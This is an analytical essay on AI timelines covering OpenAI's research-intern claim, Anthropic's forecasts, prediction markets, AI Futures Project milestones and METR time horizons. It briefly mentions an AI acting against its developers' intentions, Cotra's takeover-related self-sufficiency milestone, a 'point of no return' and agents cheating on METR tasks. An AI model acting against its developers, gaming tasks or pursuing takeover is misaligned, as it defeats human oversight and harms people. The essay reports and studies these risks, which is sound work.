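Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the roadmap with Altman. The Decoder reported that the AI research intern planned for 2026 would significantly speed up human researchers, and that the 2028 researcher would be fully autonomous and run independent projects. Altman called both dates "plausible" and described the goals as the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He also said, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

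On September 6, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Its announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the evidence is about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. The median researcher used them only modestly in January, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay. One in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. The agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, compared with less than one until June. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

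These figures measure how much work researchers hand over, which could be a lot even if the AI does it badly, so success rates matter more. OpenAI had an AI system classify researchers' sessions with agents by how long a person would need for the task and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once, and those tasks are much shorter than "a few days".

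OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can change a success rate considerably. Suppose 60 out of 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 75%, but if all of them failed, the true rate is 60%.

OpenAI's claim is still believable, because its definition allows for human direction and human interns need correcting too. But it is hard to say what a missed target would have looked like, since OpenAI did not specify a minimum success rate or a maximum amount of supervision. The October description, of a system that significantly speeds up researchers, is harder to meet. For that, OpenAI cites the "broader impression many of us have internally", and warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measurements.

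Outside reports mostly repeated the claim and attributed it to OpenAI. The headline of *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026) describes the intern's work as "menial tasks", which undersells a system that can do several days of a skilled researcher's work. Ammon News noted that OpenAI made the announcement a day after acknowledging another incident of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. Outsiders could not repeat the measurements because they came from the private work of OpenAI's staff. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman saying those words at the company's developer conference on September 29.

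### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on AI policy, Anthropic gave three different forecasts for powerful AI. On its website, it wrote that it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". In its submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which gives the earliest likely date. A page earlier, it told the government without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029.

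Both documents list the same four properties. Powerful AI would:

1. match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines;
2. use every interface available to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet;
3. reason independently through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when necessary;
4. control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

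In mathematics, the models of late 2026 have the first property. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model has helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems and scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The evidence is less clear in other disciplines. *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Astra set new records on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics. Test scores are weaker evidence than the discoveries that win Nobel Prizes, however. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark was still predicting that people and AI would together make a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026).

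The second property is nearly met. Astra works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs, and Fried reports that OpenAI says it can produce things including circuit boards, 3D scenes and a draft tax return. TechSpot reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes to finish tasks on OSWorld, a test of computer use, compared with 75 for its predecessor, Sol.

The third is harder to judge, because a task's length can mean how long the AI works on it or how long a person would need. Anthropic's wording suggests the AI's working time, while OpenAI's figures on its researchers' tasks use the time a person would need. An agent might run for two days on something a specialist could finish in an afternoon. OpenAI's figures also show people stepping in often, at least up to July, before Astra's release. Anthropic would accept some of this, since it compares powerful AI to a highly capable employee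 who asks questions.

The fourth property has the least evidence. Designing a circuit board is different from running the machine that makes it. Still, Anthropic asked only for the ability to control equipment through a digital connection, which is much easier than building a capable robot.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's forecast looks roughly right for work done on a computer and unproven for science outside mathematics and for physical equipment. The forecast period ends in a few months by the website's wording and in a year by the submission's. Anthropic named no tests or scores for any of the properties, so people could still reasonably disagree in 2027 about whether the forecast came true. By August 2026 the company had also loosened its wording. Its website said that powerful AI would come "in the next few years" and be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in "many fields", where Anthropic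 had earlier written "most disciplines".

### AGI as near, past, here and irrelevant

Executives made all of these statements about AGI within 21 months.

| Date | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" |
| January 2025 | Altman | AGI has "become a very sloppy term" |
| February 2025 | Nadella | Claiming an AGI milestone for oneself is "nonsensical benchmark hacking" |
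| October 2025 | Altman | The term is "hugely overloaded" |
| December 2025 | Altman | "AGI kinda went whooshing by" |
| September 2026 | Altman | "Irrelevant marketing term" |
| September 3, 2026 | Brockman | "Welcome to the AGI era" |
| September 6, 2026 | Huang | "AGI has arrived" |

Altman's two statements about AGI in January 2025 are easier to reconcile than they seem. In the first, which Time quotes from his blog, he qualified his claim about knowing how to build AGI with the phrase "as we have traditionally understood it". In the second, an interview that PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* summarises, he said that people could call any of OpenAI's five levels AGI, and that he preferred the levels to asking "is it AGI, or is it not AGI?" Someone can believe that a technology is near and still think its name is a poor one, though it is harder to see how a company can know how to build something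 it cannot define.

In 2024 Altman predicted that AGI would arrive within five years and "whoosh by" with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. In an interview that Kantrowitz published on December 18, 2025, as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, Altman suggested that this had already happened. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs", he said, adding that they had not changed the world that much yet. He proposed that people agree on this so that they could move on to superintelligence. He suggested a new threshold for superintelligence, a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or leader of a large laboratory than any person could, even with help from AI.

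If AGI can pass without anyone noticing, no one could have recorded its arrival date. The prediction is also very hard to disprove, because people would expect a quiet year both under Altman's account and if AGI had not arrived.

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Satya Nadella objected to companies declaring their own AGI. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it reasons to want a late date at the time, but the objection holds regardless of his motives, because a company that declares its own AGI chooses the definition, the test and the day of the announcement. Nadella's standard, the world economy growing by 10% a year, would prevent this because nobody could miss such growth.

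Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" but avoided officially declaring that AGI had arrived. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them, "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI was using it as one. Altman had said much the same days earlier.

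Journalists who wanted to check the claim had to choose a definition. Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the charter's definition, which concerns most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials did not include a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work. Astra may have done well on it, but the missing score would have been the most relevant evidence on whether the model met the charter's definition.

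Huang's declaration was also good publicity for Nvidia's products. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he mentioned in the same post that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* called the declaration an attempt to sell the next generation of chips and noted that he had declared AGI before.

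### Betting on an announcement

People can bet on whether a company will make the kind of official declaration that Brockman avoided. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists the rules of one such market on the exchange Kalshi. A contract pays out if any company officially announces before January 1, 2031 that it has achieved AGI, even if nobody has tested the system. The company must state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count.

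On June 8, 2026 the prices implied a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. That same month, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was February 2033. The traders and the Metaculus forecasters are different people, but they were also forecasting different things. The probability of an announcement is

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI).

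Suppose one trader thinks AGI is 50% likely by some date, with a 70% chance that a company announces it if it exists and a 10% chance that one announces it if it doesn't. That gives a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40% chance of an announcement. A more cynical trader thinks AGI is only 20% likely, but puts the chance of an announcement at 80% if it exists and 30% if it doesn't, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%. Both would pay the same price for a contract that pays out if a company announces AGI by that date, so no one can tell from the price alone how likely they think AGI is.

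The word "any" also matters, because the market accepts every publicly traded company and any private company that at least two of the listed news organisations cover. If 20 companies each had an independent 5% chance of making an announcement, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The first announcement settles the market, so the date depends on the company most willing to make one, which need not be the company with the best AI.

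The later prices are odd if announcements depend only on how capable AI is. They imply a 36% chance of no announcement before 2029, but only a 7% chance that the first announcement comes in 2029 and a 2% chance that it comes in 2030. AI will presumably be more capable in 2030 than in 2029, so an announcement should be at least as likely that year. Perhaps traders expect companies to lose interest in the term, or perhaps few of them trade on distant dates.

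A narrower market, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, had April 2026 prices of 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Despite its title, it resolves on an announcement of AGI, with OpenAI as the only source. An earlier report by The Information gave similar odds, 11% to 15%, that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year.

The market was still open four months after Altman said "we built AGIs", so an offhand remark in an interview evidently does not count. Brockman's statement comes closer to qualifying, since he was the company's president speaking at an official launch. But he was giving a personal view, and Android Authority reported that he stopped short of declaring AGI on OpenAI's behalf. His statement probably does not qualify under rules that require an official and explicit announcement.

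### Plans, or messages to an audience

Company target dates could be internal plans that outsiders can later check, or messages to investors, staff and governments. OpenAI's intern target best supports the first reading. The company named a month almost a year ahead, admitted that it might fail, and reported back on time, including some unflattering figures. Altman also tied the target to plans to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

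Anthropic gave its date in a letter that asked the government for, among other things, tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and more government capacity to test AI models. The prediction of powerful AI "during this Administration" makes these requests urgent for the officials reading. Amodei addressed policymakers again in January 2026, when he warned that powerful AI might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*). But a company that sincerely believed the date would have written much the same letter, and not every proposal in it suited Anthropic's business. Anthropic accepted that the government should require developers like itself to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical risks to national security.

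The evidence about investors is mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* saw a commercial purpose in the phrase "AGI era" because OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public, but later that month Altman told CNBC that he had no timeline for doing so. Roytburg found that the stock market did not react to Huang's remarks. Investors may have discounted a chip seller's enthusiasm, or they may already have expected AI this capable.

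A target date can be both a real plan and a useful message. Company targets are decent evidence of what a company is trying to build and roughly when, but much weaker evidence that it has succeeded, because the company also judges its own results. OpenAI's intern target was more informative than any declaration of AGI, but it would have been even more so if the company had published the definition and a pass mark in October 2025.

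OpenAI still has time to do this for its March 2028 goal, whose wording has already changed. In October 2025 Pachocki described a fully autonomous researcher, while the September 2026 post describes one "that can work under human supervision". A system that needed a person to rescue every project halfway through would not meet the first description, but OpenAI could plausibly announce that it met the second.

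## Forecasts that use several milestones

OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher are two steps towards AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts dates for a longer series of such steps. It became known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group has largely dropped the term AGI because people define it so differently, and now uses it only as a loose name for the whole series.

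### Five milestones in place of AGI

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out five milestones.

| Milestone | What it means | How the model makes it precise |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replaces an AI company's entire coding staff | Working alone, it matches the company's human coders working without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Makes all human AI researchers obsolete | It is also an AC, and its research taste is as good as if every human researcher matched the best one |
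| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Is far better than any human AI researcher | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
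| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional |

"Research taste" is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The first two milestones concern work inside AI companies because an AC would let a company run experiments faster, and a SAR could develop better AI without people.

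The SIAR definition uses standard deviations to measure how far one researcher is ahead of another. If the median researcher is at 0 and the best is at s, a SIAR is at s + 2s = 3s. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is nine above it. No human population would ever contain someone at that level, so although the definition is exact, nobody could check it against real people.

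### Dating the first milestone

The model of December 2025 started from METR's time horizons for software tasks. The forecasters extended the trend and guessed what time horizon would be enough to replace a coding staff. They then adjusted for three things:

- computing power and staff may grow more slowly in future;
- AI may speed up its own development;
- time horizons may grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

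They ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produced a spread of dates.

The result depended heavily on guesses. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters and a former OpenAI employee, lowered the time horizon he thought an AC needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A critique stored by Longterm Wiki found that changing the one number that sets how far growth exceeds an exponential could move the date for an AC from 2028 to 2049.

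In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now u₀, an AC corresponds to an uplift of u, and uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, the wait in months is

t = d × log₂[(u − 1) ÷ (u₀ − 1)].

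Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an AC and a doubling time of five months. On those estimates, an AC would arrive in 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, in May 2028.

The present uplift is the least certain of these figures. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study, was 1.04, which would push the date back to spring 2030.

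A third method used the revenue of the leading AI company. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

These were their forecasts for an AC in August, after adjusting the model's results for things it leaves out.

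| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three dates for a 10% chance are within five months of each other, but those for a 90% chance are up to 40 years apart. The forecasters agreed that an AC might come very soon and disagreed mainly about how long it could take if it did not.

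### From automated coding to superintelligence

After the first milestone, research taste matters more than coding. The time from an automated coder (AC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends on how much the faster coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. Further gains in coding speed help less and less because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run.

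Once AI does all the research, the question is whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. The model tracks how long AI takes to double the speed of its own development. Suppose the first doubling takes time d and each later one takes b times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

d × (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹).

If b is below 1, progress keeps accelerating. The model behind *AI 2027* used a b of about 0.7, so if the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months. The December 2025 model had a median b of 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste. With the same first doubling, ten doublings would take about 13 years, though growth in computing power would shorten that time. In 38% of that model's simulations, b was below 1.

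The forecasters have less confidence in this part of the model. TED-AI depends on the step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else, which they call "very rough".

### The update of November 2026

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and then to November 2027. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, had given only even odds of one arriving before 2029.

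Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2 to the power 0.8). None of their August forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November above 4%.

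They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of a combined benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
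| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software is enough for an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on figures from or about Anthropic and could all be wrong for the same reason, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

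The group had also revised its forecast a year earlier, in the opposite direction. Its December 2025 model put a milestone close to an AC three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because it gave AI a smaller effect on research before coding was fully automated. METR's report suggested that this effect was already large. Before that report, progress had seemed to lag behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In November the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

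Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns AI research and not the step from a SAR to TED-AI. People who expect that step to be slow usually think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds. The step matters because

P(TED-AI before 2028) = P(SAR before 2028) × P(TED-AI before 2028, given a SAR before 2028),

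assuming that the SAR comes first. Suppose two people both give a SAR a 60% chance. If one thinks TED-AI would follow in time with 60% probability and the other with 10%, their forecasts for TED-AI are 36% and 6%.

Tadepalli also doubts how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, and one model suggests that doubling the usual growth in that would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. He also questions how much faster AI makes the researchers themselves. By his calculation, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which he converts to a speed-up of about 1.3. (OpenAI's question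 compared its newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the speed-up compared with no AI at all would be larger.)

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so the disagreement over a SAR is fairly small. The larger disagreement is about what a SAR would lead to.

### Milestones chosen for their consequences

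Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that anyone who expects AGI to change the world should name the milestone that would do it and explain why. In a 2026 essay, she compares AGI to a cloud that looked like a single point from far away. Now that AI is inside the cloud, it meets some people's definitions of AGI and falls well short of others', partly because its abilities are so uneven. She suggests four replacements for the term.

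| Milestone | What it could lead to |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | An intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as people | Massive, permanent job losses |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that could do without people |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | A radical change in how people should treat it |

These milestones could arrive in any order, and someone worried about employment has no particular reason to forecast consciousness. Toner recommends the term "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. She considers that term vague too, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for the term to be useful.

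The third milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, comes from Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she defined it as a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings, and would eventually have to invent new technology as materials ran short. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

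She chose it because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also doom itself, so the milestone bears directly on that risk. It also reveals disagreements that vaguer terms hide, because many people who think AGI already exists would find her forecast absurd.

Unlike HLMI, this milestone requires adoption as well as ability. If people still run every power station, AI that could run one doesn't count unless it could take over quickly once those people were gone. Cotra considers the adoption requirement an advantage because she expects chip makers and AI companies to automate as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important. She also expects a period when a few people still do some of the work and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them.

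In November 2020, Kokotajlo forecast a different milestone, giving about even odds that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. Mowshowitz describes this as the time after which human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome. For anyone trying to prevent a disaster, this is the most useful date to know because it is their deadline, which comes before the disaster itself.

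The date of the point of no return may be the hardest to establish. Researchers can test an AI's coding, but the point of no return depends on what people could still have done, so they might pass it without noticing and disagree about it for years afterwards.

### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

In November 2026 Kokotajlo discussed the future of AI with Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower change. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two dates are for different things, so the 13-year gap between them doesn't measure how much the two disagree.

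Erdil and Kokotajlo also estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Both considered this disagreement fairly small and thought the world needed a serious plan either way. Patel had expected a debate but found more agreement than he had anticipated.

Erdil's 20% is also compatible with his median of 2040. He may think an intelligence explosion is possible soon but unlikely, and that full automation would take much longer without one. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so people can check those predictions soon.

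Even when two people forecast the same milestone, their dates don't show why they disagree. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but HLMI to arrive late, because they think the scores are weak evidence about HLMI. Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company with longer timelines than his, differ crucially on this point.

### Whether more thresholds solve the problem

In the AI Futures Project's milestones, a SAR must also qualify as an AC, so it cannot arrive before one. This avoids a problem with the expert surveys, in which researchers put the automation of every occupation decades after the automation of every task. Using several milestones also helps show where forecasters disagree. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected an AC sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later. If both had given only a single AGI date, their views could have looked nearly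 identical.

Early milestones may also provide evidence about later ones, though perhaps not very much. In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, such as solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In August she judged in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She did not automatically raise her odds on the more extreme milestones, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

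Each milestone still lacks most of the parts that a dated threshold needs. The milestones are better defined than AGI, but the tests for an AC and a SAR are largely thought experiments. In its later updates, the group says an AC has arrived when a company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. No company is likely to carry out that test, so forecasters have to rely on reports from staff, whose answers depend on what they are asked. In an informal poll at Anthropic, researchers reported working up to 12 times faster, while Tadepalli derived a speedup of 1.3 times from OpenAI's survey.

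No outside judge decides when a company has reached a milestone, and the evidence is mostly private. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only because it had access to the company. An AC could therefore exist for months before outsiders knew, and the group has no rule for whether the milestone is dated from when the AC first existed or from when outsiders learned of it.

People also confuse the milestones with one another. Tadepalli's main argument depends on separating a SAR from TED-AI, yet he sums up the group's forecast for TED-AI as a prediction of superintelligence, which the group defines as well beyond TED-AI. The group has done something similar. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median date for "AGI" as 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 in November 2020. The 2050 figure comes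 from his forecast for HLMI, and the 2030 figure is his forecast for the point of no return. The apparent 20-year change within 2020 may be partly due to this difference in milestones.

### One year in the headlines

Newspapers have often reduced the group's work to a single date. After the December 2025 model came out, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories.

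The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident of 2027, which was its mode, or single most likely year, when it published the scenario. Because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates, the medians for TED-AI were later than the mode, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Journalists had compared the old mode with a date from the new model, which made the delay look larger than it was. Several had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date based on Lifland's estimates. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, to December 2030, and Lifland's about three and a half years later, to January 2035.

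The group conceded that it had not displayed its earlier medians prominently. It added a note to *AI 2027* and changed which forecaster's numbers its website shows first. But the scenario's title still includes a year, and the full title of the November update ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Two weeks later, Lee and Thompson (2026) summarised the arguments in *The five most important debates in AI right now* and asked whether recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself without human intervention, was coming in 2027.

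That question also leaves out a condition of the group's forecasts. Since August 2026, they have assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Before then, the forecasters had not agreed on whether to assume this. If the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2027, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so a SAR in 2027 is more likely than not only under the group's condition.

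## Graded measures of AI capability

Many forecasts for these milestones start from a graded measure, as the AI Futures Project did when it extended the trend in time horizons. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. People can use either measure without deciding whether AGI has arrived, but both depend on choices that a single published number does not show.

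### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates a time horizon.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
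2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve passes 50%. The 80% time horizon works the same way.

The curve uses the logarithm of task length. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the length of a task, it has the form

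P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ],

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented agent with h = 8 hours and k = 1. It has an 80% chance of finishing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a 32-hour one. If k were 0.5, its 50% time horizon would still be eight hours, but its 80% time horizon would fall from two hours to 30 minutes.

A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long an AI can work without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A two-hour time horizon means even odds on two-hour tasks on average, not on each one. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer,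 and an employee who knew the code would often be quicker.

Measured time horizons have risen fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so AI reached the upper end of Cotra's range more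 than a month before the end of the year.

### Whether the tasks are still hard enough

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if the model fails plenty of the tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the newest models still failed relatively few tasks overall. In March the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than a working week. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

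The November update added much longer tasks, so the set is hard enough again. The drawback is that most of its human times are estimates. Paying several experts to spend weeks on every long task would be slow and expensive, and many of the experts might fail.

METR also added judgement tasks that no program can mark. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and staff scored the designs. They found none good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been rated "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to fit a curve, so the headline time horizon mostly reflects performance on work with checkable answers.

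### How far to trust a time horizon

Even when the tasks are hard enough, the exact time horizon is uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that the choice of tasks could often move a time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting a different but reasonable curve could lower a recent model's 50% time horizon by up to 35% and double its 80% time horizon.

The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, then

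(c × later time horizon) ÷ (c × earlier time horizon) = later time horizon ÷ earlier time horizon,

and the error cancels. It would not cancel if METR had tended to give the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

A steady doubling time also need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

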